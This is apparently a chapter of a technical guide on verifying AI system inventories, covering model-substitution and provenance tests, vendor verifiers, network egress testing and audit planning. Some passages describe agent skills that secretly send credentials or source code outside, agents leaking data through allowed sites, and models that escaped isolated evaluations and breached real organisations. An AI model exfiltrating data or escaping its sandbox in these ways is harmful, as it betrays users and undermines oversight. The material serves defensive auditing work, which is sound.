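| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that does less computation per token | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model, so detection depends on both which model a host substitutes and how the host serves it. Doubling the number of requests didn't improve detection in the last case.

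Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests when the company calibrated it on the same honest configurations. The company adapted the older test itself and has an interest in the comparison. But the result is plausible, because allowing for more kinds of honest behaviour raises the limit that a substitute has to exceed to be detected.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to many models. Its audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change 8% of the time. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. A tester who gets a positive result should therefore rule out a change in reasoning effort before reporting a substitution.

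### K2 Vendor Verifier

A model's developer may also want to check how other companies run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the weights of Kimi K2, and many companies host the model. The *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks whether their versions behave like Moonshot AI's own.

The verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have a program do something, such as look up an order. EvalScope, a separate project, adapted it as *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. This version sends the host a fixed set of 2,000 prompts, half of the original set, and compares the responses with a stored baseline from Moonshot's official API. It reports two main measures.

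Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls in the correct format. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{prompts on which both call a tool}}{\text{official API's calls} + \text{host's calls}}$$

If the official API calls a tool on 1,000 prompts, the host calls one on 950, and both call one on 900 of the same prompts, the score is (2 × 900) / (1,000 + 950), or 0.92.

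Checking only the format of tool calls can miss differences in how often a model makes them. In Moonshot's November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the model made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's own API and 1,703 through the host Fireworks, or 13% fewer, and every call from both was in the correct format. The model made 1,984 calls through Moonshot's faster Turbo service, so even the developer's own endpoints differed slightly.

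The verifier tests the host's claim that it is serving Kimi K2, but not Moonshot's claims about the model. Moonshot's API is the standard, so any fault in it counts as correct behaviour.

Moonshot is independent of the hosts in the sense that they don't pay or choose it. But it competes with them by selling access to the same model, so it could gain if their services looked worse. It also chose the prompts and the measures. These concerns matter less because others can run the test, as EvalScope's version shows. However, the prompts are public, so a host could route them to a better copy of the model.

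A host can get a low score without having swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a user of vLLM, a popular program for running models, debugged Kimi K2's tool calls with the verifier. The fix included updates to the chat templates, the files that put a conversation into the format the model requires. The faulty templates came with the model, so a host could have used Moonshot's own weights and files and still scored badly.

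Moonshot has since introduced a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the verifier adds image questions and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models so they can fix problems before release. This should improve the services, but it also gives hosts time to prepare for the test.

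### Does a new model derive from another?

Northquay says that it trained quay-chat-8b from another organisation's starting model. A less open supplier might present such a model as entirely its own. The two-sample test is unsuited to detecting this. Further training changes a model's answers, so a difference between two models doesn't rule out that one was built from the other. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

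The best evidence that one model was fine-tuned from another comes from their weights, if the tester has both sets. The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so a developer could renumber them and their connections without changing any answer. Two models that started from separate random weights should not resemble each other unit by unit, while a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's numbering and similar weights. The tester measures the resemblance, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures it again after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than all 999 shuffles, the chance of that happening with unrelated models is one in 1,000.

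*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A seller could hide the resemblance by renumbering the units, so the paper also offers a test that first matches units by their behaviour, though this version no longer gives an exact error rate.

A tester with only API access has to look for similarities in the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspected descendant agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Across collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the descendants the test identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all descendants. The models had at most four billion parameters, so the error rates may be different for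 large commercial models.

Two developers who used much of the same training data could also produce models that give similar answers without sharing any weights. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family generally gave more similar answers than models of the same size, and they suggest that training data explains this.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found this model identifier in an outgoing request:

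accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere makes Cursor, and "rl" fits reinforcement learning, a method of further training. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* says the identifier appeared in a response rather than a request, but both accounts give the same name.

The name alone was only a strong lead, since an engineer can call a model anything. Both companies confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

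There may also have been technical evidence. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* says Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. This is a weaker source, and it wrongly calls one of Cursor's vice-presidents a co-founder. A shared tokenizer would be limited proof anyway, because a developer can use another company's tokenizer and train new weights.

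None of these accounts mentions a statistical test of descent, and it's unclear whether one would have worked. Cursor says that about three-quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 came from its own training, which could have changed the model's answers a great deal. The identifier was visible by accident. VentureBeat notes that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. A tester should look for such identifiers but can't treat their absence as evidence that a model is original.

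### When no trusted copy exists

Nobody outside the developer has a closed model's weights, but if a reseller claims to offer the model, testers can compare the reseller's API with the developer's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services.

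Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints run by API resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models, and another three were well outside the expected range. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence that the model was substituted, but not as proof. They didn't contact the resellers during the audit because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

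If the developer itself makes the claim, as with a private version of quay-chat-8b, the tester has no outside reference but can still check whether the model's answers stay consistent. The tester saves a large set of answers at the start and later runs the two-sample test on new answers to the same prompts, using a different random selection of prompts each time so that Northquay can't easily recognise them. A clear change while the inventory still lists version 3.0 is a discrepancy, though new serving software could also explain it.

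Repeated tests need a stricter threshold. With a 5% false alarm rate, twelve monthly tests have a $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per test, the chance is 11%. A series of passes suggests only that the model was much the same each time it was tested. The endpoint may have served the wrong model from the first day, or a different model between tests.

Remote attestation could link the endpoint to the inventory if Northquay agreed to provide it and the signed report covered the loaded weights. Cai and colleagues found that running an eight-billion-parameter model inside protected hardware reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a busy service. The host still needs suitable machines and a reason to take part.

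## Does the system contact only the network destinations it declares?

A tester who can reach quay-chat-8b only through its API cannot see which other services Northquay's servers contact. If the tester can install a copy on a network they control, they can record every connection it makes. They can then compare that record with the inventory to check whether the list of destinations is complete and whether each destination receives only the data Northquay declares.

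The claim about data is harder to test, and many customers will care about it more. A bank might accept a chatbot that sends its version number to an update server every night, but not one that sends account details to the same server.

### How suppliers declare egress

The G7's system data flow element covers this information, and CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, has fields for it. Ecma (2025), a standards organisation, adopted version 1.7 of the format in December 2025. Northquay's entry for its translation service might look like this:

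| Field | Northquay's entry | What it declares |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | https://translate.example.com | The address the chatbot calls |
| Authenticated | True | The service requires credentials |
| Trust boundary | True | Using the service takes data outside the area the operator trusts |
| Data classification | Customer messages not in English | The kind of data involved |
| Data flow | Bi-directional | Messages go in and translations come out |

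The direction of flow is relative to the service, according to HexDocs documentation for a library that reads the format. A customer's message sent from the chatbot to the translator is therefore "inbound", even though it leaves the chatbot. A supplier may also enter "unknown", which leaves no claim about direction to test.

CycloneDX defines services as external APIs that the software "may call", so a listed service that the chatbot never contacts during the test does not contradict the inventory.

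Manufacturer Usage Description, or MUD, describes less than CycloneDX, but a network can enforce it. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, published the standard, also known as RFC 8520. It suits connected devices with a narrow purpose, such as cameras and thermostats, and works in four steps:

1. When the device joins a network, it announces the web address of its MUD file.
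2. A program called a MUD manager downloads the file and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. The manager turns the file's entries into rules for the local switches or routers.
4. The network equipment lets through traffic that matches the rules and blocks the rest.

The manufacturer can identify a cloud service by its domain name. *RFC 8520 on Manufacturer Usage Descriptions Released* explains that the manufacturer can describe local traffic in general terms such as "same-manufacturer", so it doesn't need to know the addresses on a customer's network.

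If Northquay sold its chatbot inside a shop terminal, the terminal's MUD file could permit only translate.example.com and updates.example.com. A network that enforced the file would block metrics.example.net, the undeclared host in the earlier example, from the first day. But a MUD file does not describe the data being sent, so the terminal could send whole conversations to updates.example.com without breaking a rule. Northquay also writes the file, so the network would permit any destination Northquay listed.

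### Recording the traffic

The tester should record the traffic on a separate gateway machine, because software on the chatbot's own machine could alter a recording made there. All traffic to the internet must pass through the gateway, so the tester also switches off any wireless or mobile connection.

The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Save the inventory, and note the chatbot's version and settings.
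2. Run the machine without the chatbot for a day, to learn what the operating system contacts by itself.
3. Start recording, and only then install and start the chatbot.
4. Use every function in the documentation, with each supported language and file type.
5. Install an update, cause some errors and restart the chatbot. Cutting off the translation service is one way to cause an error.
6. Leave the chatbot idle overnight and over a weekend.
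7. For each connection, record the name lookup that preceded it, the destination's address, the time and the number of bytes in each direction.
8. Compare the results with the inventory.

In step 2, the tester might dismiss the chatbot's traffic as background if the operating system uses the same destination. Logs on the chatbot's machine can help the tester tell the two apart. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes Sysmon, a monitoring tool that can record which program looked up a domain name or opened a connection. The tester can check that the logs are complete by comparing them with the gateway's recording.

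The idle period matters because some software sends data when nobody is using it. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of complaints about AI coding tools, includes one user's report that the editor Trae, while idle, regularly contacted more than five domains associated with its maker, ByteDance. The report is anecdotal, but a tester could check it in an evening.

Settings can also change the result. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent sends usage metrics, error reports and feedback separately, and a user can turn each off. The defaults depend on which cloud provider supplies the model, and turning off metrics can also disable unrelated features. A tester should begin with the default settings, which most customers will probably keep, and then repeat the test with each opt-out to see whether it works.

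### Marked test data

To find out which inputs leave the system, the tester puts a marker in each one, a piece of text that appears nowhere else. Northquay declares that its chatbot sends only non-English messages to the translator. The tester might mention a customer called Quillbarrow in an English message and one called Tessendier in a French message. If "Quillbarrow" appears in the traffic to translate.example.com, the chatbot is sending more than Northquay declared.

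Most traffic is encrypted, so the tester needs an intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts each connection, records it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The chatbot's machine has to accept the proxy's certificate. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used such a proxy to study AI assistants that run as browser extensions. They opened a fresh browser profile for each experiment so that data saved in one would not affect the next.

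A plain-text search can miss a marker that has been compressed, encoded or hashed. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of 20 AI chatbot websites, decompressed it, and searched for each item in several encodings and as the output of common hash functions. Hashed data can still identify a person, because a company that already knows a customer's email address can compute its hash and recognise the customer when the same hash arrives from elsewhere.

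Fake passwords and access keys are useful markers because no legitimate function should send them anywhere. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a test of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an AI agent. The researchers planted fake credentials, and if a skill sent them to an outside address, they treated that as one sign that it needed manual review.

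If the tester finds a marker in the traffic, the input containing it left the system. Not finding the marker is much weaker evidence that the input stayed, because a program can encrypt data a second time before sending it or send a summary that leaves the marker out.

### What encryption leaves visible

Some programs accept only the supplier's own certificate, so the proxy cannot read their traffic. The tester can still see the destination's network address, when each connection started, how long it lasted and how much data it carried. The host's name is usually visible too, in the name lookup or in the message that opens the connection, although newer protocols can hide it in both places.

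The volume of traffic alone can cast doubt on a declaration. If a customer types 300 characters and the chatbot then uploads two megabytes to updates.example.com, the upload probably contains more than a version number. Timing helps connect the upload to the message. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of traffic from AI agents, includes an example in which bursts of traffic appear near the start of each model call or tool use.

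*Detecting Shadow AI* summarises several methods for extracting information from encrypted traffic. One attack on AI services reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Another, Whisper Leak, inferred the topics of prompts from packet sizes and timing across 28 models. AgentPrint, which identifies the agent that produced a stretch of traffic, reached an F1 score of 0.866.

These methods produce statistical guesses that will sometimes be wrong. A tester can use them to decide where to look next, but should not report from packet sizes alone that updates.example.com received customer messages.

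### Comparing the record with the declaration

Suppose Northquay's inventory for version 3.0 declares three destinations: the translator, the update server and billing.example.com. After a week of recording, the tester might have these results:

| Result | What the tester saw | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared destination | The chatbot sent about 3 KB to metrics.example.net every ten minutes, even when idle. | The list of destinations is incomplete. |
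| Declared destination never seen | The chatbot did not contact billing.example.com. | The test may have missed a function, or the entry may be out of date. There is no discrepancy yet. |
| Undeclared data at a declared destination | The marker from an English message reached translate.example.com. | The description of the data is wrong. |
| Unreadable content | The chatbot uploaded 40 KB to updates.example.com at each start, and the proxy could not decrypt it. | The destination matches, and the claim about data remains unverified. |

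Northquay may own metrics.example.net, in which case other companies may not have received anything, but the inventory still omitted this destination. The chatbot may have sent the English message to the translator because it uses the translator to detect each message's language. That design would be innocent, but the description of it would still be inaccurate.

Even if all the destinations a tester observes are declared, others may receive the data, because a declared destination can pass it on. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft Copilot sent traffic for Clarity, a Microsoft service that records website visits for later replay, through Copilot's own address. On ChatGPT, requests to chatgpt.com included fields related to two analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig. A tester who looked only at destinations would have recorded this traffic as going to the chatbots' own makers.

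Nor can the tester see whether the owner of translate.example.com forwards Northquay's customer messages to another company.

### Privacy labels compared with traffic

Too few inventories with egress lists have been published so far to measure how often those lists are wrong. The closest evidence comes from app stores, where developers declare what data their apps collect.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data each app sent with its Apple privacy label. Developers write these labels, and Apple states that it has not verified them. The labels of 3,423 apps (67%) did not match. Of these, 3,281 left out data that the app sent, and some labels had more than one kind of error. The researchers selected apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, among other criteria, so the share across the whole store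 could be much lower.

The study also found that developers can make inaccurate declarations without being dishonest. App developers build in code from advertising and analytics companies, and they rely on those companies' guides to learn what the code collects. Of 18 guides, 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. Code from Flurry, an analytics company, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but Flurry's guide did not tell developers to declare location. Northquay could make the same kind of mistake if crashnote's documentation did not list where the library sends its reports.

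Newer hardware shows a similar pattern. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) reports an automated test of 324 apps for the Apple Vision Pro headset. Of the 247 apps that produced network traffic, 188 broke at least one of their own disclosures. About 61% of the privacy-related data flows lacked proper disclosure. The researchers call this a lower bound, because automated exploration with limited time does not reach every part of an app.

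### AI assistants and plugins

Vekaria and colleagues ran 200 experiments, pairing ten popular browser assistants with 20 websites, half of them private pages such as health records. They also listed what each assistant's developer had declared in the Chrome Web Store. Three of the ten show how differently a declaration can fail:

| Assistant | Declared data | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
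| Perplexity | None | It sent the address of a page to its own server when asked for a summary. |
| Merlin | Personal information and location | It also sent page contents and form entries, including a social security number, to its own server, and users' questions to Google Analytics. |
| Harpa | Personal information, activity, web history and website content | It sent full pages to its own server, as declared, but its store page also stated "we do not collect or sell userdata". |

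Harpa's structured declaration was accurate on this point, but the sentence on the same page was not. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) found a similar mismatch for ChatGPT's Android app. The store label listed only device and other identifiers as data that the app may share with third parties, while OpenAI's privacy policy allowed wider sharing with service providers. Different definitions of "sharing" might explain this. A tester who finds two conflicting declarations should compare the traffic with both and report the conflict.

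Jazlan and colleagues sent the same prompt, "pregnancy test near me", to all 20 chatbots. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity. The privacy policies of all three named some recipients but not Clarity. This is worse than naming none, because a reader would reasonably assume the list was complete. Eight other policies described recipients only in general terms, while those of Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the companies involved.

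These figures come from one session per chatbot, plus extra sessions in private mode, so another recording may find more. Jazlan and colleagues did not see Grok send prompt text to outside companies, but IMDEA Networks' preliminary study *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reports that Grok exposed the exact text of messages in page metadata that TikTok's tracker collected.

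*What's on Your Mind?* (2026) compared the policies of 25 Android apps that offer therapy or life coaching with the apps' code and network traffic. Of the apps the researchers ran with monitoring, 90% failed to disclose at least half of their built-in trackers. The researchers found no evidence of malicious intent. They could not see calls from the apps' own servers to AI companies.

Plugins add another layer. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, which can send data to outside services through connections called Actions. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, examined 5,286 GPTs that had Actions:

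| Does the privacy policy cover the data the GPT can send? | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partly, or only in vague terms | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| No, or there is no usable policy | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| The tool could not read the policy | 232 | 4.4% |

Disclosure was far worse for the most revealing data, text from the conversation. Of about 2,400 cases where an Action requested it, only ten had complete disclosure. An earlier study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), notes that the GPT interface does not show users which Actions a GPT contains, so many people would not know which policy to read.

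Carrillo and colleagues compared policies with each Action's technical description, not with recorded traffic. They then built three small services of their own and confirmed that GPTs passed full conversations to them. Some creators had apparently assumed that ChatGPT would first remove names and other sensitive details.

The rates for agent skills depend even more on how the researchers chose their sample. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that, of 4,287 skills an earlier scan had flagged as suspicious, 762 (18%) triggered at least one warning sign while running, such as contact with an undocumented domain. The researchers treated a warning sign only as a reason for further checks.

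### What 300 clean runs establish

Now suppose Northquay removes metrics.example.net and the tester repeats the work. The tester carries out 300 runs, each consisting of one conversation with a freshly installed copy, and sees no undeclared contact. If the chatbot makes an undeclared contact in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

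The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore report an upper bound of about 1% per run. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations a day would make about 100 undeclared contacts daily and still have about a 5% chance of passing the test.

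The runs must also be independent. Suppose the tester does 30 runs on each of ten days, and the chatbot uploads data only on certain days. All 30 runs on one day will then give the same result, so the tester has only ten independent observations. The upper bound becomes $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26% of days.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If every test conversation was in English or French, it does not apply to a customer who writes in Korean. It also fails if the chatbot can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could during emissions tests.

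A recording of network traffic can miss code that sends data, because that code may not run during the test. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a skill called report-brief-sync, which appeared to tidy up reports but contained a hidden branch for sending the agent's login details to an outside address. The agent in the test noticed the suspicious code and refused to run it, so the recording contained no network request, but another agent might have run it. Reading the delivered code for addresses can catch what a recording misses, although a simple search would not have found this address because the skill assembled it from separate parts.

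### Agents that choose their own destinations

An ordinary program contacts addresses that its developers or operators have set, but an AI agent with a web browser or a command line can contact an address it has just found in a customer's message or on a web page. No supplier can list these destinations in advance. If Northquay declared "any website", no contact would count as undeclared.

Skills make this worse because they usually declare no outbound network destinations. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a demonstration in which the security company Mitiga published a skill that posed as a testing utility. Once a developer installed and activated it, the skill sent the project's entire source code to an outside server, and the audit log stayed empty. Li and colleagues argue that detecting such a transfer requires a statement of the skill's normal file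 access and network activity.

For an agent, the supplier or operator should therefore enforce a limit on destinations as well as publish a list of them. The simplest limit is an allow list at the gateway, which blocks every destination not on it. The tester can then directly check which destinations the network permits, rather than an open-ended claim about what the agent will do.

However, *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when a sandbox blocks an action, the steps that depend on it never happen, so an observer does not learn what the agent would have done next. A tester can therefore run the agent twice. The first run uses a closed environment with fake credentials and imitation servers that answer the agent's requests, and the tester records everything the agent attempts. The second run enforces the real allow list.

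The agent's own account cannot replace the system or network records. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) keeps agents' reports separate from these records because an agent's report that it refused or skipped a command does not establish that it did.

An agent can also send data out through destinations on the allow list, such as a public site where anyone can create an account and upload files. The tester should note who could receive data through each permitted destination and use markers to check what the agent actually sends.

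The tester should also check that the limit works rather than take the operator's word for it. In July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI reported a similar failure involving Hugging Face. Environments that developers thought were isolated had given models access to the internet. To check Northquay's limit, the tester can set up a harmless server that is not on the allow list, try to reach it from inside the agent's environment, and check the server's log to confirm that nothing arrived. The tester should repeat this after every change to the network or the agent, since a single new rule can let traffic out.

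## How is a whole test planned, scored and reported?

A test of a whole inventory applies several of the methods described so far to one release of one system. Before seeing any results, the tester should decide what to test, on which machines, and what would count against the supplier. Otherwise the tester can easily excuse a mismatch or interpret a vague claim to fit the results.

### The plan

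1. Save a dated copy of the inventory and of the artifacts it describes.
2. Split the inventory into separate claims.
3. Write down what result would contradict each claim.
4. Choose a method for each claim and note what access it needs.
5. Run the tests and keep every result, including failed runs.
6. Send any discrepancies to the supplier, and check its reply.
7. Publish a verdict on every claim, including those the tester could not test.

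Step 1 matters because suppliers revise their inventories. CISA asks authors to correct errors promptly, so Northquay might properly issue a new version halfway through the test. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* allows an inventory to have a serial number, a timestamp and a version number that goes up by one with each change. All three are optional, so the tester should also hash the file. The tester then judges the saved copy and mentions any later correction in the report.

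The tester should also record the artifacts' hashes, for the same reason. *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) explains that registries can attach an SBOM and its signature directly to a container image's hash.

In step 2, each claim should be narrow enough to get a single verdict. "The chatbot sends non-English messages to translate.example.com" combines a claim about a destination with a claim about data, and one could be true while the other is false. The tester also has to decide whether Northquay claims that its list is complete. CycloneDX lets a supplier mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown. If Northquay marks its component list as incomplete, an unlisted library does not contradict it, though customers would still want to know about the library.

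In step 3, the tester has to be specific. For the claim that the chatbot contacts only three destinations, the tester might write: "One connection from the chatbot to any other host contradicts this claim. Connections that the operating system makes without the chatbot do not count." The tester should also write down how much testing is enough to call the claim reproduced, such as 300 conversations with no undeclared contact.

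The tester can hash the finished plan and give Northquay the hash. Northquay can't work out the plan from the hash, so it can't prepare for the test. After the test, the tester shows Northquay the plan, and Northquay can check it against the hash to confirm that the criteria did not change.

### Access levels

The choice of method depends on what the tester can reach.

| Access | Claims the tester can test | What the tester still cannot see |
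|---|---|---|
| Public files | Hashes of published models; signatures and attestation chains; rebuilds, if the source code is public | What Northquay's servers run |
| Customer account | Whether the API's answers fit the listed model; declared types of input and output | Files, components and outgoing traffic |
| Test copy on the tester's own network | Components in the delivered software; network destinations; data in traffic the tester can decrypt | Whether the production servers run the same software |
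| Production host | Which model and libraries the servers load; whether all servers match | How Northquay built the software |
| Build system and training records | Build inputs and tools; hashes of private datasets; parts of a training run | Anything Northquay did not record at the time |

A tester can answer different questions with each kind of access, so one with access to the build system still needs the other kinds, including an ordinary customer account.

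The limit in the last row is serious for AI systems. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, which describes a project to verify AIBOM claims, notes that facts about training data, a model's ancestry and its build settings may be unavailable after deployment. If Northquay did not record them during training, even full access to its computers may not reveal them.

### Trade secrets and contract terms

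A supplier may refuse access because it wants to protect trade secrets. This can be a reasonable concern, since a private dataset may be the main thing that sets its product apart. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers that buy AI systems, suggests three alternatives to full disclosure:

- Escrow: a neutral party holds the material and releases it only under agreed conditions.
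- Third-party review: an outside specialist examines the material and reports the findings to the buyer.
- Tiered disclosure: the buyer gets more detail in return for stricter confidentiality.

Some tests reveal very little. For example, a tester can visit Northquay's office, hash the private dataset with their own program and leave with only the 64-character hash. Northquay may also withhold a detail and say that it has done so. CISA says that authors should have a process for questions about redacted security information, and that customers may treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data.

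A buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract. Foley recommends that vendors promise accurate and complete records, give notice of material changes before they reach production systems, and pass the same duties on to their subcontractors. It also recommends audit rights if inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure. That is too late for a routine test, which needs access before anything has gone wrong. A contract that supports the plan above could therefore add these terms:

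- The buyer may have any release tested without first showing that it has a fault.
- Northquay supplies a full list of its production machines and gives access to the ones the tester selects within an hour.
- Northquay keeps old releases, build inputs and logs for an agreed period.
- Northquay has ten working days to reply to the findings and can ask the tester to remove trade secrets, but it cannot block the verdicts.

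Without the last term, Northquay could use a confidentiality clause to suppress a bad result.

### Cost

The available cost figures are for parts of such a test or for comparable work in other fields. The statistical audits of model APIs described earlier cost less than a dollar each, and the road tests that led to the Volkswagen case were funded by an award of about $69,000.

The tester can estimate the rest from working time. If copying and hashing the files on one server takes ten minutes, 59 servers take about ten hours and 299 take about 50. A script would shorten this considerably. Repeating a training run could cost more in computing alone than all the other tests combined.

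A tester with a limited budget should begin with the claims that would harm customers most if false, and run the cheap tests early. The report should list every claim the tester skipped to save money.

### How many machines to check

Suppose Northquay runs its chatbot on thousands of servers and claims that all of them load the listed model. The tester cannot check every server, so they draw some at random. The calculation used earlier for 300 clean conversations also gives the sample size. If a fraction $p$ of a large fleet deviates from the inventory, $n$ random machines have a 95% chance of including at least one deviating machine when

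$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The tester rounds the answer up to a whole machine:

| Share of machines that deviate | Machines needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When a fleet is large, its size hardly affects how many machines the tester needs to check. A fleet of 10,000 needs about the same sample as a fleet of 100,000. A small fleet needs a smaller sample because each machine checked is a noticeable share of the total. If five machines in a fleet of 100 deviate, a sample of 45 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

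If all 59 machines match, the tester has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the fleet deviates. That is much weaker than Northquay's claim about every server. If 1% of the machines deviated, a sample of 59 would miss all of them 55% of the time.

Deviating machines may also be concentrated in one place. Suppose that in a fleet of 2,000 servers, 40 in one region never received an update. A random sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of missing all 40. A tester who suspects such a pattern can draw a separate sample from each region.

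### Who picks the machines and the date

The calculation works only if every machine has the same chance of selection. If Northquay chooses the 59 servers, it can choose the ones it has just updated, and a clean result then gives no information about the others. Even an honest engineer may bias the sample by offering the machines that are idle that day.

The tester should therefore get the full list of machines, save it and draw the sample from it with a random number generator. Northquay could leave servers off the list, so the tester should compare it with another source, such as the network addresses that answer customers' requests. If Northquay suspects the tester of choosing unfairly, the two can agree to base the draw on the result of a public lottery held after the tester has saved the list.

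Northquay also should not know the date of the visit in advance. With a week's notice, it could update any servers it had forgotten or switch off an undeclared data feed. The staff who repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat came unannounced for this reason. A contract could allow a visit on any working day within three months. The tester should name the selected machines only when ready to copy their files, and record how long Northquay takes to provide access.

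### When a result expires

CISA says that each new software version or update should have its own SBOM. A test result needs renewing for the same reason. If Northquay releases version 3.2, the results for version 3.1 still apply to the old files, but customers no longer use those files.

A tester can sometimes reuse results from an earlier version. If a file in version 3.2 has the same hash as in version 3.1, any result that depends only on that file's contents still applies. Properties of the whole system, such as its network destinations, need a new test because one changed setting can alter them.

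Some results go out of date even without a new release. Javier Martinez of the security company Sysdig says, and Bisi agrees, that a scan reflects only what was known when it was run, because researchers report new vulnerabilities every day. A tester who reports on 25 September that no component has a known flaw should not expect that to still be true in October.

Online services are the hardest case because some change many times a day. CISA acknowledges that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm the producer and the operator, and suggests that an API could provide snapshots. A tester could likewise check hashes and component lists automatically at each release and repeat the full test after major changes.

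### Testing the tester

A report of no discrepancies could mean that the inventory is accurate or that the tester is bad at finding errors. One way to tell is to plant known discrepancies and count how many the tester finds. Software engineers call this error seeding.

Someone other than the tester, such as the buyer or a second testing firm, prepares several copies of the chatbot with its inventory. Most copies contain one planted discrepancy, and the rest contain none. The tester knows that some copies are altered but not which ones. The copies should be isolated from production servers, where a planted fault could harm customers.

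Suppose the tester gets these results:

| Planted discrepancy | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| One changed byte in a weights file | 5 | 5 |
| An unlisted library, installed in the normal way | 5 | 5 |
| An unlisted library compiled into the server program | 5 | 1 |
| Contact with an undeclared host, but only after an error | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The tester found 70% of the discrepancies overall but missed four of the five libraries compiled into the program, so a clean component list from this tester is weak evidence about such libraries. The samples are also small. A tester who finds only 55% of a certain kind of discrepancy on average would still find all five about one time in 20.

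The test includes unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Without them, a tester who reported a discrepancy in every copy would get a perfect score. If the tester reports a discrepancy in three of ten unaltered copies, readers should be cautious about the tester's other findings.

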